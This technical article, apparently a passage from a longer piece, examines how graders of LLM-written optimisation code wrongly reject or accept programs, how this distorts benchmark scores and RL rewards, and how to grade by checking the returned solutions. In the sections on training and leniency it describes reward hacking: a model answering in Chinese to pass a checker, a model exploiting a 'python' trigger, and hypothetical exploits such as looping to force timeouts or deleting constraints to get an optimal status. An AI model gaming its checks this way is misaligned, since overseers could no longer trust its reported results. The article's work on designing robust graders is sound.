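$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.02 = 0.548.$$

The system loses 6 points to wrongful rejections and gains 0.8 from wrong programs that pass, so its score is 5.2 points too low on average. Adding problems to the benchmark doesn't shrink that gap, although it reduces the typical random variation in the score from about 2 points with 500 problems to about 0.2 with 50,000.

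Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true pass rate by subtracting $\alpha$ from the score and dividing by $1 - \alpha - \beta$, which is 0.88 here. Real improvements are scaled by the same factor, so a system whose true pass rate rises by 10 points gains 8.8 points in score. But benchmarks rarely measure either error rate, and the rates can differ from one system to the next.

Suppose a grader requires an optimal status from a solver, and three systems have different habits. System A lets every solver run finish. System B sets a time limit in a fifth of its correct programs, and half of those stop without a proof. System C writes a heuristic for a quarter of the problems it gets right, so those programs have no solver status at all. With $\alpha$ at 2% throughout, and a few other rejections for system A, the scores are:

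| System | True pass rate | False rejection rate | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, runs to completion | 57% | 2% | 56.7% |
| B, sets time limits | 60% | 10% | 54.8% |
| C, uses heuristics | 62% | 25% | 47.3% |

The published order is the reverse of the true one. If all three had the same error rates, the scores would still be too low, but the order would be right.

These rates are invented, but SIRL's results in EfficientOpt show how large $\beta$ might be. If all 77 timeouts of the 32-billion-parameter version were correct programs, the grader passed 118 correct programs and rejected 77, which makes $\beta$ 39%. The true value could be anywhere from zero to 39%. When a system fails most problems, $\beta$ can be large even if only a small share of the recorded failures are correct programs.

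Leads in published comparisons are often small enough for wrongful rejections to matter. *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SIRL, reports an average accuracy of 62.1% for its 7-billion-parameter model and 61.0% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3. If the two models had the same true pass rate, a difference of about two percentage points in $\beta$ would be enough to produce that lead.

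### Errors in the answer key

A grader that handled every solver status correctly would still reject correct programs whenever the stored answer is wrong. If 10% of the stored values are wrong, the wrongful rejection rate $\beta$ is already about 10%.

Chen and colleagues describe the errors in the usual test sets as minor, which is hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' experts finding a mistake in 54% of IndustryOR problems. Chen's group reviewed the sets and changed questions and answers, mainly in NL4OPT and IndustryOR. However, their scores for DeepSeek-V3 and other rivals come "from original or reproduced papers", and the paper doesn't establish that those systems were graded against the corrected answers, so a lead of 1.1 points is weak evidence.

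In the paper on MIPLIB-NL, Li and colleagues list infeasible models, missing constraints and wrong objective directions among the faults in widely used benchmarks, and argue that such noise inflates reported performance. This happens only if the wrong programs that pass outnumber the correct ones that fail. With $p = 0.60$ and $\beta = 0.10$, that requires $\alpha$ above 15%. This is plausible if language models tend to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the answers, but much less so if the models' wrong values are scattered.

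### What SIRL rewards

During reinforcement learning, a language model writes several programs for each problem, a grader gives each program a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring programs. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when an automatic check supplies the reward.

Chen and colleagues believe they were the first to apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to optimisation modelling. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, on 10,000 synthetic problems with eight attempts at each. In the first stage, a response earns 0.5 for putting its reasoning, model and code in the required format, 1 if the code runs, and 2 if the value is within 0.01 of the stored one. The second stage adds 1 for a correct answer whose model uses an advanced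 technique, such as binary variables.

The paper's introduction lists feasibility status among the rewards, but the formulas in its appendix have no term for feasibility or any other solver status. What happens to a non-optimal result therefore depends on what the program returns. The sample programs in the paper work like the courier's four-line script, printing the objective value only if Gurobi's status is OPTIMAL. Otherwise they print that they found no optimal solution, which leaves the accuracy check with no value to compare. For a response in the right format, the first-stage rewards would be:

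| Result | Format | Execution | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, solver finishes | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Correct model, time limit, no value printed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong model, solver finishes | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Code crashes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A correct model that runs out of time gets the same reward as a wrong one. A program that printed its incumbent anyway might get the full 3.5, but the paper doesn't specify how the reward code extracts the value.

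The stored answers need the same scrutiny because they also come from language models. The team had a model attempt each problem in ten roles, such as "a meticulous optimization analyst", and then chose among the responses by weighted vote. Each response received points for its objective value, direction of optimisation, number of binary variables and number of other integer variables. The points for each feature were the square root of the number of roles that agreed with the response on it. The objective value from the highest-scoring response became the reference.

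Suppose six of the ten roles forget that the carmaker with 81 hours can only sell whole cars. They agree on 2,025 and on having no integer variables, while the other four agree on 2,020 and on two integer variables. All ten maximise revenue and use no binary variables. The scores are

$$2\sqrt{6} + 2\sqrt{10} \approx 11.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\sqrt{4} + 2\sqrt{10} \approx 10.3,$$

so 2,025 becomes the stored answer, and every program that returns 2,020 loses 2 points during training. Next, the team removed problems on which a 32-billion-parameter model matched the stored answer in eight of ten attempts, because they were too easy. This filter probably keeps most of the mislabelled problems, since a value that correct programs don't return is hard to match.

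The result is worse when the problem itself is infeasible. If a role's program was infeasible, the team sent it back and asked for a new model to "address the flaws in the previous attempt". That is sensible when the program contains an error, but for the hospital ward, all ten roles would be told to fix a model that was already right. A role that relaxed one of the ward's rules would get a numerical answer, and if enough of the others did the same, that number would become the reference answer.

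### One rejection in a group of eight

The reward alone doesn't decide what a model learns, because training compares attempts with one another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders in training, give the formula from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

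$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same problem. The result, called the advantage, is positive for attempts that training should make more likely and negative for those it should make less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct program has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$. If the grader rejects one of the two because its solver stopped at a time limit, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.331, and the rejected program's advantage is $-0.125 / 0.331 \approx -0.38$. The last column below shows the opposite error, where the grader passes both correct programs and one of the wrong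 ones.

| Program | No errors | One correct program rejected | One wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | +1.73 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| Correct, fails | – | −0.38 | – |
| Wrong, fails | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.77 |
| Wrong, passes | – | – | +1.29 |

The rejected program now has the same advantage as the six wrong ones, so training discourages a correct method. Training also reinforces the other correct program more strongly than before, including whatever distinguishes it from the rejected one. If the difference is that the rejected program set a time limit, the model learns not to set one. Its programs would then lose their incumbent solutions whenever an external timeout killed them.

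If the grader rejects both correct programs, all eight rewards are zero, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A grader that only compares numbers would reject every correct answer for the ward. If one of the wrong programs happened to return the number on file, it alone would be rewarded, with an advantage of +2.65.

SIRL's rewards give the same figures within a group if all eight programs are in the right format and run, because normalising removes the difference between a 0-to-1 scale and a 1.5-to-3.5 scale. But Chen and colleagues use a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, and normalise across a mini-batch, which can include programs for several problems. A rejected program that earns 1.5 is below average if a third of the programs in the mini-batch earn 3.5 and the rest earn 1.5. Early in training, when many programs crash, the average may be below 1.5,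 in which case training reinforces the same rejected program just for running.

### How often graders reject correct work

No published study appears to isolate the share of rejections that a status mismatch causes, in optimisation or anywhere else. That share is hard to extract from results such as SIRL's, where 88.1% of programs ran and returned a valid result on the OptMATH benchmark. The other 11.9% includes crashes and all other failures to return a valid result, and the paper doesn't break them down by solver status. No study seems to have compared optimisation models trained with and without these rejections, either. The direct measurements of the effects of wrongful rejections come from other fields.

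In software engineering, Liu, Dai and colleagues asked coding agents to revive scientific programs that no longer ran and to rebuild engineering software from specifications (*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, 2026). Hidden programs graded the work, and the team found 28 defects in its own grading materials. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the language model.

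Some of the causes would be familiar to anyone grading optimisation code. Four tolerances were tighter than the specified method could reach, much as a grader might require a smaller gap than the one at which the solver stops. In another task, three models returned identical currency figures that contradicted the reference because the reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined.

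The 24 and the two are counts of defects, not error rates, since one defect may affect a single run and another hundreds. The imbalance may also be partly due to how people look for faults, because they tend to investigate surprising failures but usually don't recheck programs that pass. One of the two false acceptances went uncorrected long enough for Liu and colleagues to make a claim they later withdrew.

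Measured rates of wrongful rejection are available for mathematics, where checkers typically compare a final answer with a stored one by fixed rules. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a standard 500-problem set, and accepted no wrong ones. On general science questions, checkers of this type accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. The cause is usually notation. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of the wrongful rejections it studied to ordinary words in the response or the stored answer.

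According to the survey, an audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of rejections, whereas $\beta$ is a share of correct answers, so the two aren't comparable. In the example with a $\beta$ of 10% and a true pass rate of 60%, about 13% of the rejected programs are correct.

Wrongful rejections have a moderate measured effect on training. *TinyV* adds a small language model that rechecks answers the rule-based checker rejects, and Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also uses a small model to recheck rejected answers, then uses the results to estimate the false rejection rate and correct the training signal. The survey reports gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points for this kind of correction with real checkers. These results are all for mathematics.

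Random errors do little harm in some experiments. If they depend only on whether the answer is correct, they multiply the gap in expected reward between correct and wrong answers by $1 - \alpha - \beta$, the same factor that shrinks improvements in a benchmark score. In one study of mathematics training, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

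Status mismatches depend on how the program is written and which problem it solves, so they aren't random. Gupta and Joshi call such errors systematic, and a model can learn to work around them. In one experiment, a model began answering in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English. An optimisation model might learn to print its incumbent whatever the status, which would be an improvement, or to set a stopping gap of 5% so that Gurobi returns OPTIMAL sooner. But it couldn't work around a grader that has no way to accept "infeasible". The survey reports that learning stalled when the checker rejected correct answers across a whole domain.

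### What leniency costs

A lenient checker can give a more accurate score than a strict one and still be worse for training. On MATH-500, a language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A system with a true pass rate of 60% would score about 64% with this lenient checker and 54% with the strict, rule-based checker, which rejects 10.4% of correct answers. The lenient score is closer to the true rate only because the two kinds of error partly cancel. For training, the factor $1 - \alpha - \beta$ is 0.50 with the lenient checker and 0.90 with the strict one.

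False acceptances also seem to do more damage than false rejections when that factor is the same. In a code-generation experiment where the factor was 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

The worst errors are false acceptances that a model can trigger at will. On a set of arithmetic tasks, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. False acceptances that a model can't trigger may do almost no harm. Weak tests on a set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

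By that standard, some lenient rules for optimisation code are much riskier than others. A wide tolerance accepts wrong optimisation models whose values happen to be close to the reference, but a language model can't easily exploit this without knowing the reference value. A rule that passed every timeout would be easy to exploit, because a program that loops forever always times out. Accepting any OPTIMAL status is nearly as bad, since a language model can often get one by deleting whichever constraint prevents it.

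Accepting a bare "infeasible" when the reference is infeasible carries some risk in training. If 5% of the training problems are infeasible, a program that always prints the word passes only those 5%, so a model that already solves 30% would score lower by switching to it. But if the infeasible problems are easy to recognise, perhaps because they all mention staff shortages, the model could learn to print "infeasible" for those without checking whether the staff can cover the shifts.

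## A grading procedure that checks the result instead of the status

A program can print "infeasible" or "optimal" without solving the problem. A rota or a delivery route is harder to fake, because a grader can check it against every constraint and calculate its objective value. Grading should therefore start from the solution the candidate program returned, and use the solver status only when there is no solution to check. The verdict is accept, reject or undetermined, where undetermined means that the evidence fits both a correct program and a wrong one.

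### From a returned result to a verdict

The benchmark needs some preparation. It should keep each problem's data in a separate file and label each reference as a proven optimum, a best-known value, infeasible or unbounded. A best-known value needs its bound, if a solver proved one, and an infeasible or unbounded reference needs its certificate. The prompt has to say which decisions the program must return, and under which names. The grader can then work through these steps:

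1. Look for a solution, whatever the status. If there is one, run the feasibility checker on it with the original data, not with the numbers in the candidate's script. Reject a solution that breaks a rule by more than rounding can explain.
2. Recompute the objective from the decisions. If the script printed a different value, record that as a reporting error.
3. Compare the recomputed value with the reference value and bound, using the tolerance set for that problem. Accept a match with a proven optimum. If the value is worse and the run finished, reject it, unless the solver's stopping gap explains the difference.
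4. If there is no solution but the candidate claims that the problem is infeasible or unbounded, test the claim against the certified reference.
5. If the run stopped early and the question is still open, run it again with more time. If that doesn't settle it, mark the result undetermined.
6. If the program crashed by itself and left no solution, claim or model, reject it.

*ConstraintBench* (2026) asks language models for decisions instead of code, and grades them much as the first three steps do. It parses the answer, tests every constraint separately and recomputes the objective from the raw decisions. It counts an answer that it can't parse as infeasible. A separate category would be better, because a rota can be feasible even if the answer has a misplaced bracket.

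The table applies the steps to each kind of reference. "Rerun" means run again with more time, then mark as undetermined if nothing changes.

| Reference | Candidate: optimal | Time limit, with a solution | Infeasible | Unbounded, or "infeasible or unbounded" | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven optimum | Accept if feasible and matching; otherwise reject, unless the gap explains the difference | Accept if feasible and matching; reject if the plan breaks a rule or the bound contradicts the reference; otherwise rerun | Reject | Reject | Rerun |
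| Best known | Accept the plan if feasible and good enough | Accept the plan if feasible and good enough; otherwise rerun | Reject | Reject if the reference has a bound; otherwise undetermined | Rerun |
| Infeasible | Reject, unless the candidate reports which rules it broke | Same as for optimal | Accept | Solve again with a zero objective; accept if infeasible, reject if a plan appears | Rerun |
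| Unbounded | Reject, unless the candidate declares a limit that it invented | Rerun | Reject | Solve again with a zero objective; accept if a plan appears, reject if infeasible | Rerun |

"Unbounded" shares a column with the ambiguous status because solvers can return it without having found a feasible solution. If a plan passes the checker on a problem labelled infeasible, the maintainers must review the label before anyone rejects the plan.

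The published score should also account for undetermined results. If a grader accepts 60 of 100 candidates, rejects 33 and can't decide on 7, the pass rate lies between 60% and 67%, and the benchmark should report both figures.

### The verdict depends on what the task tests

Suppose the best-known plan for a problem costs 500, and a candidate returns a feasible plan costing 505 with an optimal status and a gap of zero. The plan is good enough under a 1% tolerance. But the status and gap mean the solver ruled out every cheaper plan, including the known one at 500, so the candidate's model must be wrong. A modelling test should therefore fail the candidate, even though the plan is usable.

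The same thing happens with the courier, whose shortest route is 412 km. Here the task sets a five-minute deadline:

| What the candidate did | Modelling | Solving | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, 412 km route, no proof by the deadline | Accept once the grader has solved the model | Accept, unless the task asks for a proof | Accept |
| Heuristic, 412 km route, no model | Undetermined | Accept, unless the task asks for a proof | Accept |
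| Correct model, but the grader killed the program before it printed anything | Accept once the grader has solved the model | Reject | Reject |
| Model omits a rule, but the 412 km route happens to obey it | Reject, if the grader notices | Accept | Accept |

A grader should give extra time only when speed isn't part of the task.

### Solving the candidate's model again

In a modelling test, the solver, time limit and stopping gap in the candidate's run all affect the status, though none of them is part of the model. The grader can remove their influence by extracting the model from the program and solving it under the grader's own settings.

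EfficientOpt requests a function that builds the model and returns it unsolved. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, describe a system that runs an ordinary script and captures the model by intercepting the call that starts the solver. By then every loop has finished and all the data are in place, so the system can record the variables, limits, constraints and objective exactly as the solver would have received them. If the script calls the solver several times, the system records each model separately.

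The grader can save this model in MPS or LP format, which most solvers can read, and load it into its own solver with a tight gap, a fixed seed and a generous time limit. A candidate that hit a time limit in CBC, one that stopped at a 5% gap in Xpress and one that returned "infeasible or unbounded" in CPLEX would then all run under the same conditions and return status codes from the same solver. The first three grading steps then apply to the new run.

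This doesn't work for every program. A heuristic has no model to export. Some scripts add constraints through a callback, a function that the solver runs during the search, and a file saved beforehand won't contain them. Route-planning programs often use callbacks to forbid routes that split into separate loops, so solving the exported model would produce such loops and the grader would reject a correct program.

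Other programs never reach the solver. Zhang and colleagues could not capture a usable optimisation model from 5,980 of 18,204 outputs (33%), mostly because the Python code crashed. The outputs came from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. These are old by now, and code from newer models probably crashes less often.

### What the candidate's own bound can prove

When the incumbent and bound meet, the solver has proved optimality only for the model it received, so a zero gap is not enough to accept a run. The drinks company needs 40 crates, but two candidates with incorrect models reach a zero gap at other values. The one that omits the rule that glass bottles must be packed separately returns 39 with a bound of 39, and the one that unnecessarily separates still and sparkling water returns 41 with a bound of 41.

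The bound of 39 still holds for the real problem, because a model that omits a rule allows every plan the company could use, so no real plan can need fewer than 39 crates. The bound of 41 is false because the invented rule excludes real plans, including the best one. A bound carries over to the real problem only if the candidate's model allows every real plan and never makes one look worse than it is, and establishing this is most of the work of checking the model.

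If the best-known cost is 500, the proven lower bound is 380, and a candidate reports 500 as optimal, then 500 is still only the best-known cost. The maintainers should keep the bound at 380 until their own model gives a better one. The candidate's bound is evidence against its model if it rules out a plan the benchmark has on file, but it can't show that the model is right.

### Testing solutions in the reference model

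CP-Bench grades programs by their solutions. It covers constraint programming, a family of methods for problems with many yes-or-no or whole-number choices, such as timetables and puzzles. *CP-Agent* (2025) describes the original set as 101 problems, 71 of which have no objective value to compare and ask only for a solution that obeys the rules. Each program must print its decisions in JSON, a standard text format, under names that the task specifies. The benchmark tests those decisions against a reference model hidden from the language model.

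A grader can run this kind of test by fixing the named variables in the reference model at the returned values and running the solver. Only auxiliary variables remain free, so the run is usually short. If the solver finds a solution, the plan is feasible, and for an optimisation problem the grader also compares its objective with the optimum. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025) also evaluate solutions in *DCP-Bench-Open*, the successor to CP-Bench, and note that this isn't straightforward because a problem may have more than one optimal solution. Comparing a plan with a single stored one would reject the other optimal plans, whereas a test in the reference model can accept any of them.

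The reference model can cause the same error if it is too strict. For a firm with two identical vans, a modeller may add the rule that van 1 carries at least as many parcels as van 2. This symmetry-breaking constraint speeds up the search and leaves the best cost unchanged. A candidate without the rule may return the best plan with the vans swapped. That plan would pass a cost comparison but fail when tested in the reference model. Michailidis and colleagues found such over-constrained reference models in their original set, as well as descriptions that left out necessary information, and corrected both by hand. In *CP-SynC*, Song and Cohen (2026) removed the symmetry-breaking constraints from the reference models in their benchmark of 100 problems.

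CP-Bench's method is less useful for runs that return no solution. The example in its basic prompt prints "No solution found." whenever the solver returns none, so a proof of infeasibility and an expired time limit produce the same message. The fourth and fifth grading steps would need a status and a model to distinguish these two cases.

### Asking whether a better plan exists

A plan that passes the feasibility test may still not be the best one, and a best-known reference can't settle that. ORSMT uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It works in exact fractions, so there is no stopping gap. For each reported result it asks:

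- Can the reported decisions be completed to a feasible solution of the model?
- Does such a solution have the reported objective value?
- Does any feasible solution beat that value by more than the tolerance?

If the answers are yes, yes and no, the result is optimal for that model, whatever the original solver reported, so a 412 km route from an unfinished run could pass. If the SMT solver runs out of time or can't handle that type of model, ORSMT returns "undecided".

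In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, from the BWOR benchmark, the program had to assign five construction companies to five stores. It returned an assignment costing 34, which matched the reference, and the SMT solver confirmed that no feasible assignment costs less. In *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one language model describes a solution in words and another judges whether it is valid, including whether a better one exists. Zhang and colleagues ran their own reproduction of this method on the same result. It rejected the assignment and proposed another with costs of 4, 9, 12, 6 and 6, which it added up to 34. The correct total is 37, and even 34 would not have been an improvement. The judgement took five language model calls and 44 seconds.

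A single bad sum is little evidence of how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues also report that Opt-Verifier's check of model structure flagged 4,576 of 7,867 cases (58%) in which the written mathematics and the code were equivalent. They count these as false positives, which is too harsh for grading purposes, because Opt-Verifier compares a model with the problem description, and equivalent mathematics and code can both be wrong. Only 4,588 of the equivalent pairs gave the right answer. Even if Opt-Verifier flagged all 3,279 others, it must also have flagged at least 1,297 (28%) of the pairs with the right answer.

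Liu and colleagues built Opt-Verifier to improve models rather than grade them, and it does that well. Across five benchmarks it averaged 64.3% accuracy, compared with 50.6% for OptiMUS, the next best prompt-based method they tested. In the reproduction, the number of correct answers rose from 4,931 to 7,070, although the revisions made 511 initially correct answers wrong. That net gain is acceptable in a repair tool, but in grading, repairing one person's model doesn't make up for wrongly rejecting another's.

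### Right answers from wrong models

The first three grading steps would all have missed the error in another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, IndustryOR problem 71. A language model had to choose how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make. Its written mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, but its code required at least as many boats as planes. At least one of these constraints must be wrong, but the best plan under either is to make 89 trains and nothing else, which earns 623 and matches the reference.

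The SMT solver finds the difference by searching for a plan that one model allows and the other forbids. Making a single plane satisfies the written rules but breaks the coded one, while making one boat and one train satisfies the coded rule but breaks the written ones. ORSMT also searches for pairs of plans that the two objectives rank differently. If it finds neither, the models agree on every plan, not just the best one. ORSMT compares two outputs of the same language model, but a benchmark could use the same queries to compare an output with its reference model.

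Such coincidences are common. Zhang and colleagues edited reference models in 12,831 ways, for instance by deleting a constraint or changing a coefficient, and proved that 10,781 of the edits changed the model. Comparing optimal values missed 44% of those changes, including 64% of the cases where the edit dropped a whole-number requirement. On a smaller set, they compared several tests:

| Test | Changed models detected (of 562) | Equivalent models wrongly flagged (of 787) |
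|---|---|---|
| Compare optimal values | 313 | 138 |
| Compare model graphs | 562 | 499 |
| Try four sample plans in both models | 427 | 4 |

The figure of 138 makes value comparison look worse than it is. In 144 of the equivalent pairs, the team had only rescaled the objective, which changes the value but not the best plan. These pairs probably account for most of the wrong flags. The graph test, similar to the one Wang and colleagues propose, accepted 288 equivalent pairs, the same number in which the team had only renamed or reordered parts of the model. The test catches every error here because it treats nearly every difference as an error.

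Different data would also have exposed the error with the boats and planes. If a plane earned 30 instead of 10, the optimum would be 1,327 for the written model, from 44 planes and a train, but only 877 for the coded model. In DCP-Bench-Open, 23 of the 164 problems have more than one set of data. Michailidis and colleagues report significantly lower accuracy when they test programs on data that the language models haven't seen.

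### Falsification tests and their limits

A grader can also test a model by changing the data, without knowing the new optimum. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, derive tests from how any correct model must respond to such changes. For example, more oven time can't make the baker's best plan worse. If a problem only minimises costs and every requirement falls to zero, the cost should fall to zero. If two products have the same role in a problem, swapping all their numbers shouldn't change the optimum. A model that fails such a test is wrong, and the failed test shows which number it mishandles.

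Li and Hai ran the tests on 326 correct models, and none were flagged. They compared these tests with an older kind that cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the model if the objective changes by less than 5%. The older test flagged 54.9% of the same correct models, because a capacity may have no effect when some other limit is tighter.

They then deliberately damaged the models. Of 5,545 damaged versions, 1,321 still had the right optimum on the original data, so a value comparison would have passed all 1,321. The falsification tests caught 40.4% of these.

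Li and Hai say that passing the tests never proves that a model is right. An invented constraint stays hidden if it has no effect on any of the data tried. If a model multiplies one number by a fixed factor, as when somebody confuses units, changing that number alone doesn't reveal the error. Only the exchange test can, and the tests as a whole caught 38.8% of such errors in the experiments. The tests also miss a doubled objective, which leaves the best plan unchanged but would show up in a benchmark with a reference value.

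The tests caught 42.9% of missing constraints when a reference formulation supplied the expected result, including every case where the reference becomes infeasible under the changed data. Without a reference they caught none, because nothing in a model that lacks a constraint indicates that the constraint should exist.

Avoiding false flags on correct models also depends on knowing what each number means. When a language model labelled the numbers from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 candidates whose values were right. About 23% of these flags identified models with real faults. The other 77% came from bad labels, such as a rate per unit labelled as a total requirement. Benchmark maintainers can avoid these labelling errors by labelling the numbers once by hand.

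### Matching the variables

A grader can test a returned plan only if it knows what each of the candidate's numbers represents. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025), from IBM, points out that very different formulations, such as a linear program and its dual, can solve the same problem. The dual of the carmaker's problem returns only a price for labour, so the grader has no number of SUVs to test.

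ORSMT matches variables by name, index and type, and leaves a comparison undecided if a decision variable has no match. Song and Cohen use functions that translate each returned solution into the reference model's variables. A language model wrote these functions and people checked them.

Specifying the output format in the prompt is simpler, since the candidate then has to do the translation. Programs can still misinterpret the format. One may number the nights from 0 and another from 1, or list the courier's depot as the first stop. An example of a valid output in the prompt would prevent most of these errors. When a plan fails almost every constraint, someone should check for a shifted index before concluding that the model is wrong.

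### Faults in the checker

Errors in a feasibility checker become grading errors. *FrontierOR* ran its checkers on all of its Gurobi solutions and investigated every rejection. Its review found faults including overly tight tolerances, incorrectly implemented constraints, mismatches in reading the output, and tests that could never fail.

Running a checker on known good solutions shows whether it is too strict, but a checker that accepts everything would also pass this test. Maintainers should therefore run it on bad solutions too. For the ward, they could take a valid rota for five nurses and break one rule at a time, for example by leaving a night one nurse short or giving a nurse a fourth shift. If the checker accepts any of these rotas, it is missing a rule.

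Language models can also write checkers, though the results are less certain. CP-SynC has several language models write checkers from the problem description alone, so that an incorrect optimisation model can't influence the test. Because these checkers may reject a correct model, CP-SynC asks for repairs only when a majority of them reject it, and the language model that wrote the optimisation model can overrule the result. This is sensible for a system looking for its best answer. CP-SynC handles statuses less carefully, because it automatically fails any run that ends as unsatisfiable, unknown or timed out and sends it back for repair. A correct model of the four-nurse ward would therefore never pass.

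A language model asked for a direct verdict has the same weakness when used as a grader. In Li and Hai's tests, DeepSeek-V4-flash rejected 96.5% of the wrong candidates, but also 35.6% of those with the right value. Some of the latter probably did contain errors, since wrong optimisation models often return right values. The language model's verdicts could help decide which undetermined results a person should read first.

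### What the checks cost

Testing a returned plan takes almost no time, because the checker only has to evaluate each constraint. The falsification tests needed about 25 solver runs per model, which took 0.014 seconds in total on benchmark problems. On a problem that takes half an hour to solve, 25 runs would take more than twelve hours.

Exact checking also takes more computation as models grow. With ten seconds per problem, ORSMT reached a decision on every captured model with fewer than five constraints, on 99.4% of those with 25 to 99, and on 82.8% of those with 100 to 999. It decided four of the 14 models with at least 1,000 constraints. ORSMT handles only linear models.

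A benchmark can save computation by running the quickest checks first. Most candidates will return a plan that either matches a proven optimum or breaks a rule, and for tests of solving or deciding, the grader can stop there. It needs to export and solve models only for modelling tests and for results that are still unresolved. It can reserve exact comparison for small models or for a sample. The sample gives an estimate of how many wrong models the quicker checks miss.

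### When a plan beats a proven optimum

Suppose the delivery company's proven optimum is 1,000, and a candidate returns a plan that passes the checker and costs 980. One of those claims must be false. The grader should mark the result undetermined, and the maintainers should recalculate the plan's cost and constraints in exact arithmetic, in case the plan exploits the tolerances. If the difference remains, they can fix the plan's decisions in the reference model and solve it again:

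- If the reference model rejects the plan, it contains a constraint that the checker lacks. If that rule is in the word problem, the checker is faulty and the candidate is wrong. If it isn't, the reference model is too strict, and 1,000 was never the optimum of the problem as written.
- If the reference model accepts the plan but gives it a cost of 1,010, the checker and the model calculate the objective differently, and the word problem has to decide between them.
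- If the reference model accepts the plan at 980, the original proof was wrong. The solver may have stopped at a wide gap or made a numerical error. The maintainers should solve the model again with 980 as the starting solution, preferably with a second solver.

Reference answers are wrong too often to ignore. Li and Hai compared the published answers for 207 NL4OPT test problems with the problems' official formulations. In 18 cases, the answer didn't match the formulation's optimum, whether or not the variables were restricted to whole numbers.

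If the candidate returned only the number 980, nobody can run these tests. The candidate most likely left out a constraint, so rejecting it is reasonable. But if several unrelated programs return the same 980, the maintainers should rerun one of them and ask for the plan. Once they correct a reference, they have to regrade every earlier candidate, including those that failed because their answers were better than the old reference.
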